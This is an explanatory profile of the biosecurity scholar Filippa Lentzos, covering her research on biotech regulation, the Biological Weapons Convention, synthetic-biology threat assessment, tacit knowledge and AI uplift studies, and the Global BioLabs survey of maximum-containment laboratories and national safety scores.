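# Filippa Lentzos: career, research and advisory work on biosecurity and arms control

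## Who is Filippa Lentzos, and how did a sociologist come to study biological weapons?

Filippa Lentzos is a social scientist who studies biological threats and how governments, scientists and international bodies assess and control them. She is Reader, a British academic rank just below full professor, in Science and International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. Her King's College London staff profile, *Dr Filippa Lentzos*, also lists research affiliations with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States. She writes a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and helps edit *BioSocieties*, a social science journal. She advises the World Health Organization and, according to King's College London's *King's biosecurity expert appointed to advise Canada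 on life sciences and health security* (2026), the British and Canadian governments.

Lentzos is a qualitative sociologist, not a weapons inspector or laboratory scientist. In a 2022 interview with The Biologist, *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been*, she described her expertise as the critical study of how people conceive of biological threats and risks, which involves a lot of talking to scientists, diplomats, defence forces, companies and officials. She uses interviews, focus groups, archives, and participant observation, in which the researcher joins in the activity she is studying.

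### Why biological weapons are hard to police

Biosecurity measures, such as locks on laboratory freezers, guard against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological agents and related knowledge. Biosafety measures, such as air filters over lab benches, guard against accidents, such as a technician catching the virus she works on. Some writers also count natural outbreaks under biosecurity. Biorisk is a broader term that covers harm from natural, accidental and deliberate events.

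Much of the difficulty in this field comes from dual use, meaning that the same research, material or tool can serve peaceful or harmful ends. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Filippa Lentzos on Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Lentzos gave the example of biodefence programmes, which states run to develop protection against biological weapons. She said that around 30 were openly declared and called them entirely legitimate. But developing protection against a pathogen also gives a programme laboratories, equipment, samples and skilled staff, which someone with other intentions could use to cause harm. She added that to turn a pathogen into a weapon, an attacker would have to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to deliver it, all of which is harder than people tend to assume.

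The main legal barrier is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, which bans states from developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. *Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefense* (2022), a summary of her research from King's, put the number of signatory states at 183 and explained that signatures give little assurance because the ban depends on intent. A fermenter full of anthrax bacteria might belong to a vaccine project or a weapons project, and it looks the same in both. When the intent is unclear, it is hard to tell whether an activity is banned.

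The treaty also has no formal verification system, and the United Nations has no standing corps of biological weapons inspectors. Lentzos told The Biologist that the negotiators soon had trouble identifying what people can and cannot misuse in the life sciences, which she contrasted with chemical and nuclear weapons. The contrast with chemistry is one of degree, since many industrial chemicals also have military uses. In place of verification, BWC members have confidence-building measures, yearly declarations in which they report on relevant laboratories, programmes and outbreaks. States therefore have to judge one another on partial information and a good deal of trust, and a sociologist can study how people form such judgments.

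### Training, and a first study of biotech firms

SIPRI's *Dr Filippa Lentzos* describes her as a biologist and social scientist by training, while King's College London says she trained first in human sciences and then in sociology. The two descriptions are probably compatible. Human sciences degrees at British universities combine human biology with subjects such as anthropology, so calling her a biologist is generous but understandable. Her doctorate, from the University of Nottingham, is in sociology. She then spent about ten years at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), which puts her arrival there at around 2002.

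Her early research was on how regulation affects start-up biotech companies, not on weapons. She published some of her early work as Filippa Corneliussen, including an LSE discussion paper, *The Impact of Regulations on Firms* (Corneliussen, 2004). A journal article on the same study, *The impact of regulations on firms*, appeared in *Law and Policy* under the name Lentzos (Lentzos, 2005). The first name, university, subject and all but a few words of the title match, so there is no reasonable doubt that this is one author.

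The study challenged a common view in socio-legal research, which examines how law works in practice, that large companies handle safety rules better than small ones. In 1993 the legal scholar Hazel Genn had found that large, visible companies with their own safety staff tended to keep up with the rules and care about them, while small firms with no obvious hazard tended to do neither. Other researchers had found that workers on larger building sites were better at following the rule about safety helmets. On this view, a biotech start-up with a handful of employees and no safety department should have done badly.

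Lentzos chose seven Norwegian firms first, because Norway's smaller industry gave her fewer to choose from, and then matched them as closely as she could with seven Scottish firms of similar age, size and line of work. All fourteen were founded between 1996 and 1999, had between five and thirty employees, and worked on drugs, diagnostics, bioscience, environmental biotechnology or marine biotechnology. Between November 2000 and March 2001 she held semi-structured interviews (a prepared set of topics, with room to follow up) with founders, managers and senior scientists. This was before her time at LSE, so she probably did the fieldwork during her doctorate.

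Lentzos began by asking people which regulations governed their research, and they answered poorly. The managing director of a Scottish pharmaceutics firm could at first think only of an ISO quality standard. With some prompting, he remembered the rules on hazardous chemicals, genetically modified bacteria, controlled drugs, radioactivity, solvent waste and duty-free alcohol, and conceded that regulation covered nearly everything the company did. Two other managers cited the rules of a British advisory committee that had handed over its functions in 1984. Some firms that worked only with biological agents or hazardous chemicals believed that nobody regulated their research.

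Corneliussen concluded that this kind of ignorance did not go with poor compliance here, although it does in Genn's model. Most of the staff held doctorates, and at university they had learned to wear gloves and goggles, handle dangerous organisms and dispose of waste properly. The regulations prescribed more or less the same routines, so the scientists followed them without thinking of them as law. They also found most of the rules sensible. They usually passed the most heavily regulated work, with dangerous pathogens or animals, to hospitals, veterinary schools or other companies, mainly because they lacked the facilities or skills to do it themselves. They hired accountants and solicitors for company law and tax.

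To describe this condition she borrowed a model from Bridget Hutter, who had studied safety on the British railways. In Hutter's account, a company first designs its safety procedures, then puts them into operation, and finally everyone takes them for granted. Lentzos placed the biotech firms at that last stage. She concluded that small firms do not necessarily know or care less about safety, and may even come close to what regulators hope for. Genn had already acknowledged that small firms with obvious hazards could be highly motivated. Lentzos extended the point to firms that, like those in biotech, depend on winning public confidence in a new technology.

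The evidence is thinner than that conclusion might suggest, because it consists of what fourteen companies told an interviewer about their own conduct, which the authorities had hardly checked. No inspector had visited any of the fourteen about their work with biological agents, or any of the seven that used genetically modified organisms about that use. The only visits were to a few of the Scottish firms, and concerned controlled drugs and radioactive materials. The interviews show convincingly that a scientist who cannot name the law may still know how to work safely, but she could not establish from them whether the laboratories were in fact safe.

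### From start-ups to the weapons treaty

The BWC has the same basic problem, on a much larger scale, as a laboratory that no inspector visits and whose staff behave well or badly largely out of habit. That similarity is the most plausible link between her early work and her later career, though it is an inference from what she published. The papers in LSE's *Items where Author is "Lentzos, Filippa"* fit it well. They include the biotech article, papers on codes of conduct as a tool for managing biorisks and on a "coherent policy logic" for regulating those risks, and a 2007 paper on the American biodefence industry. Others deal directly with the BWC, including one on strengthening its confidence-building measures. She also wrote with the sociologist Nikolas Rose on how states govern insecurity through contingency planning, protection and resilience.

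The same idea appears in the later research that King's summarised in *Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefense*. Lentzos and her team distinguish three modes of regulation. Coercive regulation, which is what most people mean by the word, consists of statutes, licences, registration and reporting requirements. Normative regulation works through codes of practice, guidelines and transparency measures. Mimetic regulation works by imitation, through standards, education and examples of good behaviour. The scientists in the biotech start-ups had followed the rules mostly in this last way, by continuing to work as they had at university.

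The comparison is limited because professional habit restrains people who mean well, and a weapons treaty also has to deal with people who do not. Scientists in a government's hidden weapons programme will have good laboratory habits too. The team responds that all three modes are necessary, including coercion, and that the tools states used during the Cold War to assess compliance are increasingly out of date for modern bioscience. They also want qualitative assessment that involves people other than government officials.

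### King's College London

Lentzos moved to King's in 2012 as part of the team that founded its Department of Global Health & Social Medicine. In 2017 King's also appointed her to the Department of War Studies, and in 2025 she moved there entirely. Her research shifted similarly, from the social study of the life sciences towards international security.

Her academic ranks are a little harder to date, because several institutions still list her old titles. She was first a senior research fellow, the title SIPRI still gives. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, dates her senior lectureship from 2021. The Biologist described her as a senior lecturer in July 2022 and King's College London described her as a reader in June 2026, so she was promoted between those dates. As a reader she has directed the master's programme in Science and International Security, according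 to Think Global Health's *Filippa Lentzos*. She now oversees dissertations for the more than 500 master's students in War Studies and teaches a postgraduate course called The Future of War.

For part of this time she also co-directed the Centre for Science and Security Studies, a group at King's that brought scientists together with specialists in politics, international relations and history to work on weapons proliferation, verification and disarmament. King's College London's *King's Centre for Science and Security Studies welcomes new leadership* (2021) announced her appointment in May 2021, jointly with Hassan Elbahtimy, who works on multilateral arms control. They took over from Christopher Hobbs and Matthew Moran.

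Lentzos's co-directorship most likely ended in 2023. She still held the post in July 2022, and *Dr. Hassan Elbahtimy*, a biography from the German nuclear verification research group VeSPoTec, dates her colleague's term as director from 2021 to 2023. No announcement gives an end date for Lentzos, and she could have left a little before or after him. She has certainly left by now, because Jack McDonald has since directed the centre, and King's College London's *Dr Jack McDonald* describes his directorship as past too. Biographies that still call Lentzos co-director, including SIPRI's, are out of date.

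### The SIPRI and James Martin Center affiliations

Lentzos holds two research affiliations outside King's alongside her university job. One is at SIPRI, an independent institute that studies armed conflict and arms control, where she is an associate senior researcher in the Armament and Disarmament Programme. SIPRI lists her subjects as biological disarmament and non-proliferation, biodefence, emerging technologies and governance, and her regional expertise as global, with particular knowledge of Britain and the United States. She already held the position when she became co-director of the King's centre in 2021.

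It is less clear what she has written for the institute. The ten works that SIPRI lists under her name all appeared elsewhere: four in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, five in academic journals, and one book, *Biological Threats in the 21st Century*, which she edited in 2016. The newest dates from November 2018, so the list omits her second edited volume, *Health Security Intelligence* (2021), and any later work she may have done for SIPRI.

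Lentzos is a non-resident scholar in biosecurity at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre on weapons of mass destruction. The centre's *Filippa Lentzos* lists many of the same subjects as SIPRI, including openness and compliance in biodefence programmes, high-risk bioscience, and the governance of new technologies. It adds deliberate disinformation about health and disease, and how intelligence agencies assess biological threats and work with academics to do so.

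## How does she think biological threats should be judged?

Lentzos thinks that governments should judge a biological threat by asking who could carry out an attack, with what skills and in what kind of organisation. Lists of dangerous germs and forecasts of what a new technology might allow do not show this. She came to this position gradually. In her early papers she asked why governments worry about different things, and declined to say which government was right.

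### Why allies saw different threats

In *Rationality, Risk and Response* (2006), Lentzos asked how bioterrorism had become a problem that governments felt they had to act on. She compared Britain with the United States, starting with their spending. A British minister put his country's extra spending on biodefence after the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about £260 million over four years. The American health department spent about $15 billion between 2002 and 2005, roughly thirty times as much at the exchange rates of the time. The comparison is rough, because the British figure covers only additional money and Britain also relied on its defence ministry's laboratories, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain a gap that size.

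The American effort was also much broader than Britain's. The United States funded nearly 1,000 biodefence projects after 2001 and set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs that had no ordinary market. In Britain, it was not clear that the attacks had led to any new initiative. Both countries, however, stockpiled medicines, restricted access to listed pathogens and rehearsed for smallpox outbreaks.

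Lentzos said she was not trying to decide whether the Americans were exaggerating the threat or the British were neglecting it. She borrowed the idea of a "risk portfolio" from Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that every society selects a few harms to worry about from all those it could. To find out who did the selecting, she proposed studying political parties, soldiers, scientists, drug companies and health officials as "thought communities", each with its own idea of what counts as evidence, and tracing whose version of the threat reached policy.

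She also drew on the French theorist François Ewald's distinction between risks that can be calculated and dangers that call for precaution. Insurers can calculate the risk of a house fire because houses burn often enough to count, but nobody can calculate the risk of a smallpox attack that way. Officials who fear irreversible harm therefore take precautions against dangers they can neither calculate nor rule out. Lentzos thought that experts on biorisk had gained influence where risks could not be calculated. She also warned that heavy spending on one kind of research shapes which questions scientists can ask later, so a country may find it hard to reverse its first choice of which threat to focus on.

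The article is more a research plan than a set of findings, and an official who has to set a budget would have some difficulty using it. Two countries can each construct a threat in their own way, and one can still be wrong about it.

In *Governing insecurity*, Lentzos and Rose (2009) compared France, Germany and the United Kingdom and identified three approaches to biological threats: contingency planning, protection and resilience. Broadly, a government that relies on contingency planning decides in advance who will do what if, for example, a smallpox case turns up at an airport. One that stresses protection tries to shield its population, such as by stockpiling vaccine. One that stresses resilience expects some harm to occur and prepares hospitals, companies and local councils to keep working through it. The approaches probably correspond to France, Germany and Britain in that order, though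 any competent government does some of each. Lentzos and Rose treated all three as ways for a liberal state to reconcile security with freedom.

### Laws, codes and colleagues

Lentzos was less neutral about what governments should do about these risks. She argued for combining law (coercive), professional codes (normative) and the copying of good practice (mimetic), three modes that her later research at King's also used. She worked towards this position in a series of articles that began with the two parts of *Regulating biorisks* (2006 and 2007).

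The most concrete of these articles came out just before a meeting of BWC members on how to put the treaty into national law. Lentzos (2007), in *Representation from the Trenches*, complained that governments talked about passing laws and punishing breaches, and left out the daily monitoring in between. She then followed a research project from start to finish and listed the points at which somebody could check it:

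- When scientists design a project, they can assess whether others could misuse the results. An American advisory board had drafted criteria for this.
- When they apply for money, the funder can ask the same question. The Wellcome Trust and two British research councils had changed their forms to do so.
- Before work starts, the law may require them to notify a regulator, as European Union rules did for some work with genetically modified microbes.
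- While the work goes on, inspectors, safety officers and colleagues can watch it.
- When the scientists submit a paper, the journal can ask for changes or refuse it. A group of editors from 32 journals had accepted in 2003 that this would sometimes be right.

The phrase in her title came from the head of a laboratory at a large Californian biotech company. He told her that once a company reaches about 150 employees, it hires professional safety staff who know the regulations but have little idea what is happening in the lab. His own team engineered viruses, and he said the real safety questions in such work were "inherently self-policed". He is only one source and has an obvious interest in avoiding outside oversight, but his account resembles what Lentzos had found in the small biotech firms.

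She agreed with him only in part. A committee of the US National Research Council preferred to leave judgments about risky experiments to scientists. The British government thought voluntary measures would probably fail in a country with many laboratories and many owners, and Lentzos agreed with the British. In *Countering misuse of life sciences through regulatory multiplicity*, Lentzos (2008) argued more generally that new rules should build on the influences already at work in a laboratory, that law needs to be supplemented by both codes and imitation, and that checks should overlap because laboratories differ so much. The case for overlap is sensible, since a colleague may quickly notice something an annual inspector would miss. Her examples show that checks exist at every stage, but not how often they catch anything.

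### Five "myths" about synthetic biology

By 2014 Lentzos was willing to assess the threat itself, in this case the threat from synthetic biology. The field's founders wanted to make living things easier to engineer by using standard genetic parts. Some of them said that almost anyone would soon be able to do this, and security experts believed them. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) identified five assumptions behind the resulting alarm and gave reasons to doubt each.

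| Assumption | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Synthetic biology removes the need for skill, so terrorists can exploit it | Professionals still struggle at every stage, and engineering brings new skills of its own |
| Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge and tools | Trained biologists do most of the sophisticated amateur work, and many community laboratories have strict rules |
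| Cheap mail-order DNA makes pathogens easy to create | Getting the DNA is an early step, and the later ones take expertise |
| Scientists could design radically new pathogens | In the best-known alarming experiments, nobody designed the result |
| Terrorists want biological weapons that kill on a huge scale | Past attacks were small, and a pathogen is not yet a weapon |

Their main method was participant observation. All three had spent years at scientific conferences, treaty and laboratory meetings, and expert committees. Lentzos had been attending biosecurity events for more than a decade. They also sent a draft of the paper to 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists, then brought them to King's for a day on 28 February 2014.

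This gave them unusually good access to how experts talk in private, but it is weaker evidence of how many experts held each view. They could not quote much of what they heard because it was said in closed meetings, so they took their examples from published documents, which they used mostly to confirm ideas they had already formed.

They also said that by "myth" they meant an assumption repeated so often that it no longer seems to need evidence, not a falsehood. They accepted that a threat exists and that preparing for it is prudent. The word was still a risky choice, because most readers take a myth to be false and the paper consists largely of reasons to doubt all five.

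The central idea is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and teamwork and cannot easily write down. Jefferson and colleagues used the sociologist Harry Collins's classification. Some tacit knowledge is weak: someone could write it down, but nobody has. Some is in the body, like the feel for an instrument. Some is collective and exists only in a team whose members know different things.

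In one of their examples, amateur biologists in Manchester found that the hardest part of a routine DNA test was handling the pipette, the tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced among them said that good technique had taken weeks to learn. In another, a student in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer microbes, gave up on laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. A participant at the King's workshop compared synthetic biology to aircraft manufacture, since planes consist of well-understood standard parts but hardly anyone could build and fly one.

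The history of bioterrorism also led Jefferson and colleagues to conclude that any future attack would most likely be crude and cause far fewer casualties than the official scenarios assumed. They counted three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. The Rajneesh cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984 to keep voters at home. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a well-equipped laboratory and tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1995, but its biological agents made nobody ill. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected at least 22 Americans and killed five.

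That is a reasonable reading of the record, but three cases are very few, and they would probably not include a catastrophe that happens once a century. The record is therefore better evidence about the typical attack than about the worst one.

### Knowledge that institutions would rather not have

In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos explained why so many experts overlooked such plain obstacles. They drew on the social scientist Steve Rayner, who held that institutions have to ignore some of what a society knows in order to function. Tacit knowledge was awkward for synthetic biologists, who could raise money on the promise that engineering would replace craft skill, and for security organisations, which needed a threat to manage. Marris and colleagues searched six influential reports on the subject and did not find the term in any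 of them.

They named two other things that policymakers preferred not to know. The first was that research does not turn smoothly into technology, because each stage of a weapons programme needs different people and a different organisation. The second was that danger depends on context, so nobody can sort genes, experiments or customers into safe and unsafe without asking who is doing what, and where.

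At the workshop, for example, one synthetic biologist said that many practical problems of laboratory work would disappear because the field was now engineering, which alarmed the security experts. Other synthetic biologists then explained that "de-skilling" meant only what had happened in the Industrial Revolution, when systematic processes replaced a few master craftsmen, and that the work would still take teams and expensive infrastructure. Marris and colleagues thought the profession played down the need for skill when promoting itself and stressed it when accused of helping terrorists. Some of this may have been ordinary disagreement, since different people were speaking. But the field still faces a dilemma, because engineering that removes the need for skill also helps outsiders, and if engineering doesn't remove that need, the field has promised too much.

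Jefferson and colleagues admitted that social scientists have an interest of their own. They tend to stress that science is complicated and social, because this makes their expertise necessary.

The companion paper's most important claim is that fears about synthetic biology were misdirected, which Marris and colleagues considered worse than exaggeration. Officials spent their time on amateurs, terrorists and published papers, and paid much less attention to professionals, state programmes and accidents.

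Lentzos has edited two books. *Biological Threats in the 21st Century* includes "The Future of Biothreat Governance" (2016), a chapter she wrote with Iris Hunger. *Health Security Intelligence* covers intelligence work on threats to health. Another book, *Synthetic Biology and Bioweapons*, was due to follow, but SIPRI's list of her work does not include it, so it had probably not been published by late 2018 and may never have been.

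### Why states worry her more than lone attackers

In 2021, Lentzos described to the Future of Life Institute much the same obstacles to making a weapon as those in the 2014 paper. Someone working alone has to overcome all of them with one person's skills, while a state can give each problem to a separate team and pay them for years. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, the actors to watch are those that can hire people who have it, as the Soviet Union did when it employed thousands of scientists and technicians in its secret programme.

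States can also build up much of the necessary skill openly, through declared biodefence programmes. Marris and colleagues had already pointed to military funding of synthetic biology. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent $35 million on one programme between 2012 and 2014 and planned to spend another $115 million by 2018. None of this is evidence of an intention to make weapons, but Marris and colleagues complained that they had found no discussion of the funding in the literature on dual use.

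The anthrax letters fit neither category neatly. US investigators attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a Department of Defense biologist. He apparently acted alone, but with skills and materials from a state laboratory. Policies designed to keep outsiders away from dangerous research do little to prevent attacks by the researchers themselves.

Lentzos's ranking of biological threats is more convincing on capability than on motive. A government could lose people and territory if its victim retaliates, but a small group that wants to bring about the end of the world may not care about retaliation. Someone could accept all her points about skill and still give more weight than she does to the rare group that has expertise and nothing to lose.

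In later remarks she has said that the barriers to misuse are falling. This is mostly a change of emphasis from 2014, when the complaint was that people described a possible future as though it had already arrived. A barrier can fall a long way and still be high. When she told The Biologist in 2022 that experiments were riskier than ever, she was still focusing on professional science, as the 2014 papers had recommended. The earlier paper is out of date on one point, though. Jefferson and colleagues noted that the price of made-to-order DNA had been stuck at about 30 cents per base pair, the unit of DNA length, since 2008, and doubted that it would fall much further, but it has since fallen well below that.

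### Can tacit knowledge be engineered away?

Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, political scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made the opposing case in a 2009 article with Scott Mohr. They agreed that tacit knowledge was among the most important barriers to biological weapons, but argued that synthetic biology was trying to remove it in a "sustained, well-funded assault". Jefferson and colleagues replied by describing laboratories as they were in 2014, where that effort had made limited progress. This does not fully answer the objection, which was about where the field was heading. The two sides disagreed mainly about how soon skill would stop mattering.

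Drew Endy, one of the field's American founders, pressed the same point on Twitter the day the King's workshop report came out. He asked what fraction of iGEM teams could reconstruct a viral pathogen if the competition's rules changed. Marris said none, because students would lack the tacit knowledge. Endy called that wishful thinking and cited a tenfold fall in costs and much more reliable genetic parts. He also thought the public was wrong to confuse a pathogen with a weapon, so he partly agreed with her on the last of the five myths.

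Artificial intelligence has since made the question more urgent, because a chatbot can do some of what an experienced supervisor does, such as suggesting why an experiment failed. For *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), researchers wrote practical laboratory questions that textbooks do not answer. Expert virologists, with internet access and questions from their own specialities, got about 22 per cent right, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent. A model can evidently supply a good deal of weak tacit knowledge, which could be written down but has not been, so the lack of such knowledge is a less reliable barrier.

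*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, which is different from knowing the answers. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and the others with the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence, against nearly 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to be sure of a real effect.

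This is roughly what we would expect from the 2014 argument, with explicit advice improving much faster than practical skill. But the result applies to beginners using models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model would help a trained biologist or a team that already has most of the skills it needs. Lentzos has not treated tacit knowledge as a reason to ignore AI, and in 2022 she co-wrote a warning about the misuse of drug-discovery software.

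## What has her research found about dangerous laboratories and AI?

In 2014 Lentzos and her colleagues complained that officials worried about amateurs and terrorists but neglected professional laboratories. In May 2021 she and Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence graduate programme at George Mason University, launched Global BioLabs, a public online map of the world's BSL-4 laboratories. BSL-4 is the highest of four biosafety levels, for lethal, contagious pathogens that are hard or impossible to treat, such as the Ebola virus. Staff usually work in sealed, pressurised suits with their own air supply.

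Nobody had an authoritative count before then. Lentzos said in King's College London's *Project aimed at improving safety in labs dealing with lethal viruses* that no international body had a mandate to oversee these laboratories and that no rule required countries to report them internationally. The claim about reporting is a little too strong, because the BWC's confidence-building measures do ask members to declare BSL-4 laboratories, although the declarations are not legally binding. According to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, only nine of the 27 countries that had or planned such laboratories published their declarations, while sixteen filed them privately and two filed none.

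### How many laboratories are there?

Lentzos and Koblentz started from earlier lists, then checked institutions' websites and searched the scientific literature. They asked the laboratories to confirm or correct the details, then sent the data to an international group of experts for review. Since countries define maximum containment differently, they used the criteria in the World Health Organization's laboratory manual. This method would easily find a public health institute that publicises its new laboratory but would probably miss a laboratory that a government wants to hide, so the map is much better evidence about accident risk than about secret weapons programmes.

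Lentzos and Koblentz counted 59 laboratories in 23 countries in *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* (2021). By July 2022 Lentzos was citing at least 67 in 25 countries, and George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* gave the same total in September 2022. The 2023 report, which appears to be the newest edition, counted 69 in 27 countries.

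All these totals include laboratories that did not yet exist. Of the 69, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were only planned. Lentzos told The Biologist that the 67 were operating or under construction, but she must have been including planned ones, since only 54 met that description about six months later. Some of the increase may also come from better searching. There is still good evidence of a building boom, because nine countries had announced plans for 12 new BSL-4 laboratories since the COVID-19 pandemic began, and five of those countries had never had one.

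The often-quoted figure of "more than 100" also counts BSL-3+ laboratories, which are BSL-3 laboratories, one level below the top, with extra precautions for riskier work. The team found 57 that described themselves this way, bringing the total to 126, of which 106 were operating.

Lentzos had expected to look beyond BSL-4 laboratories. In Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity*, she called them "the very tip of the iceberg" and agreed with colleagues who doubted that they posed most of the risk. Scientists have used BSL-3+ laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to do gain-of-function research, which here means making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. No international guidance defines BSL-3+, and the 2023 report found little or no research on whether the extra precautions make such work safe enough.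 BWC members do not have to declare these laboratories. The team could count only those that use the BSL-3+ label, so its count of 57 is probably too low.

The map also showed that about half of the BSL-4 laboratories with known floor space were smaller than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a singles tennis court. The one at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had about 3,000 square metres and was the largest in the world in 2021. Over 60 per cent of BSL-4 laboratories were government-run public health institutions, and fewer than 20 per cent were defence laboratories. About three-quarters were in urban areas, which the team defined as having more than 50,000 people within two and a half miles. Being in a city makes it easier to diagnose patients, but an escaped virus could infect more people there.

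### What the safety scores measure

For the 2023 report, the team graded each country on 41 measures: 18 for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and five for the oversight of dual-use research. One measure was whether a country required laboratories to keep an inventory of their pathogens. Another was whether it had rules on screening orders for made-to-order DNA, and only two countries did. Countries got points mainly for published laws and regulations, not for guidance or voluntary codes.

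| Area | Countries scoring high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| All three combined | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Canada came first, with 46 points out of 48, and was the only country to score high on dual-use research. France got full marks for biosecurity but one point out of ten for dual-use research. India, which had two BSL-4 laboratories and planned four more, scored 11 overall. In King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), Lentzos pointed out that many of the Asian countries now building these laboratories scored poorly. They have time to pass better laws before the laboratories open.

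The scores measure what laws a country has, not whether people obey them. China and the United Kingdom both scored 18 out of 20 for biosafety. But a good safety culture needs people to own up to mistakes, and Lentzos told The Biologist that people in very authoritarian countries do not. If she is right, two countries with the same score could differ greatly in laboratory safety. The scorecard mostly measures coercive regulation, only one of the three modes she considers necessary, but laws are much easier to compare across 27 countries than habits.

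The "only a quarter" figure in the 2021 article refers to countries with BSL-4 laboratories, although the headline gives the impression that a quarter of laboratories are safe. Lentzos and Koblentz took the figure from the Global Health Security Index, a ranking led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. About a quarter of these countries scored high in the index for biosafety and biosecurity. The team's own scorecard later produced almost the same fraction, seven countries out of 27, but only when it combined all three areas. On biosafety alone, more than three-quarters scored high.

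### Why accidents worry her more than weapons

"I don't lose sleep over biological weapons," Lentzos told The Biologist in 2022. She thought people should take the threat seriously without hyping it, and that nuclear weapons were still the greater worry. Laboratory accidents concerned her more, because more people than ever were working with dangerous pathogens, in more laboratories and on riskier experiments. Even if the chance of an accident in each laboratory stays the same, the total risk rises as the number of laboratories grows.

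She also distrusts scientists' confidence in their own safety. She said people tend to underrate familiar risks, such as crossing a road. Scientists also advance by winning grants and publishing papers, and nobody rewards them for taking longer over a risk assessment.

Lentzos described several laboratory failures to the Future of Life Institute. In the late 1970s, smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Britain and infected someone on the floor above, the country's last smallpox infection. A few years after Britain's large foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, a smaller outbreak began when the virus leaked from a laboratory through a pipe. In the United States, staff at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten but still viable smallpox virus in a disused closet.

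None of these caused a large outbreak. Lentzos has questioned predictions of mass casualties from bioterrorism because past attacks were small, and by the same reasoning the typical laboratory accident would seem fairly minor. But there is probably a precedent for a much worse accident. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to viruses from the early 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial. No bioterrorist attack has spread disease nearly as widely, so her ranking is reasonable, though it depends heavily on this one disputed case and on the trend in laboratory building.

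Her worry about accidents is compatible with her concern about state programmes, since the same new laboratories add to both risks.

### The dispute over risky virus research

Lentzos thinks some experiments are hard to justify however good the laboratory is. In 2022 she and several colleagues published a paper in *Science* on self-spreading viruses, which scientists modify in the laboratory to pass from one animal to the next. Such a virus could, for instance, carry a vaccine through a population of wild rats or bats that nobody could catch and inject one by one. Lentzos and her colleagues objected that researchers had yet to show "credible paths to upsides".

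An injected vaccine stays in the animal that receives it, but a virus that spreads can mutate, may reach other species, will not stop at borders and cannot be recalled if something goes wrong. Virologists had therefore long been wary of releasing such viruses, and Lentzos and her co-authors feared that this norm was weakening.

Supporters of the research answer that waiting also does harm. Lassa fever and rabies kill people every year, and vaccinating the animals that carry them could stop infections at the source. Daniel Streicker, who studies rabies in vampire bats, and his colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that developers could reduce the danger by choosing viruses that infect a single species and testing them in stages. Their argument is a serious answer to the technical risks, but it leaves open who should decide on a release when the virus might cross into a country that never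 agreed to it.

Virologists argue that research on dangerous pathogens, such as experiments on how a virus infects cells or changes hosts, can help health agencies decide which animal viruses to watch and help companies design vaccines. In early 2023 more than 150 virologists signed a statement warning that imprecise talk about gain-of-function research could lead to rules that block useful work. They pointed out that the term also covers many harmless experiments, and that the United States already had extensive oversight. Lentzos and Koblentz accept much of this. They wrote in 2021 that laboratories are essential for saving lives, and they expected more gain-of-function research on coronaviruses because scientists want to know which ones might jump to humans. They objected that much of this work happens in countries with no oversight of it.

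Lentzos's answer to the virologists is mostly about who assesses the risk. She told The Biologist that scientists are competent in their own projects, but that few have training in security, risk or ethics and it is unfair to expect them to be experts in everything. She therefore wants people with that training to take part in the assessment. She said that the *Science* paper was meant to bring more people into the debate, but that such engagement was very hard to get.

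Lentzos has proposed that every journal article include a section on how others could misuse the research. Publishers have at least begun to discuss something similar. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes a September 2025 meeting at which journal publishers and editors reviewed existing practices, including declarations by authors. Scientists who know they will have to write a section on misuse might think about the question earlier. But the experiment is over by the time an editor reads the section, which is why Lentzos's 2007 list of checks began at the design stage of a project.

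According to King's College London, she also launched a report at UN headquarters in New York on the governance of high-risk pathogen research. This was most likely *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research* (2024), by a task force that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had convened. Broadly, the report urged scientists, funders and governments to consider the risk of a pandemic before such research begins and to look for safer ways to answer the same question.

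Agreement among nearly 200 governments is slow, and any one of them may be able to block it. Lentzos has therefore proposed a "Plan B", in which small groups of willing states make agreements among themselves. The International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, where national authorities share good practice, is already a modest example. In 2021 only nine of the 23 countries with BSL-4 laboratories were members, including Canada, Britain and the United States.

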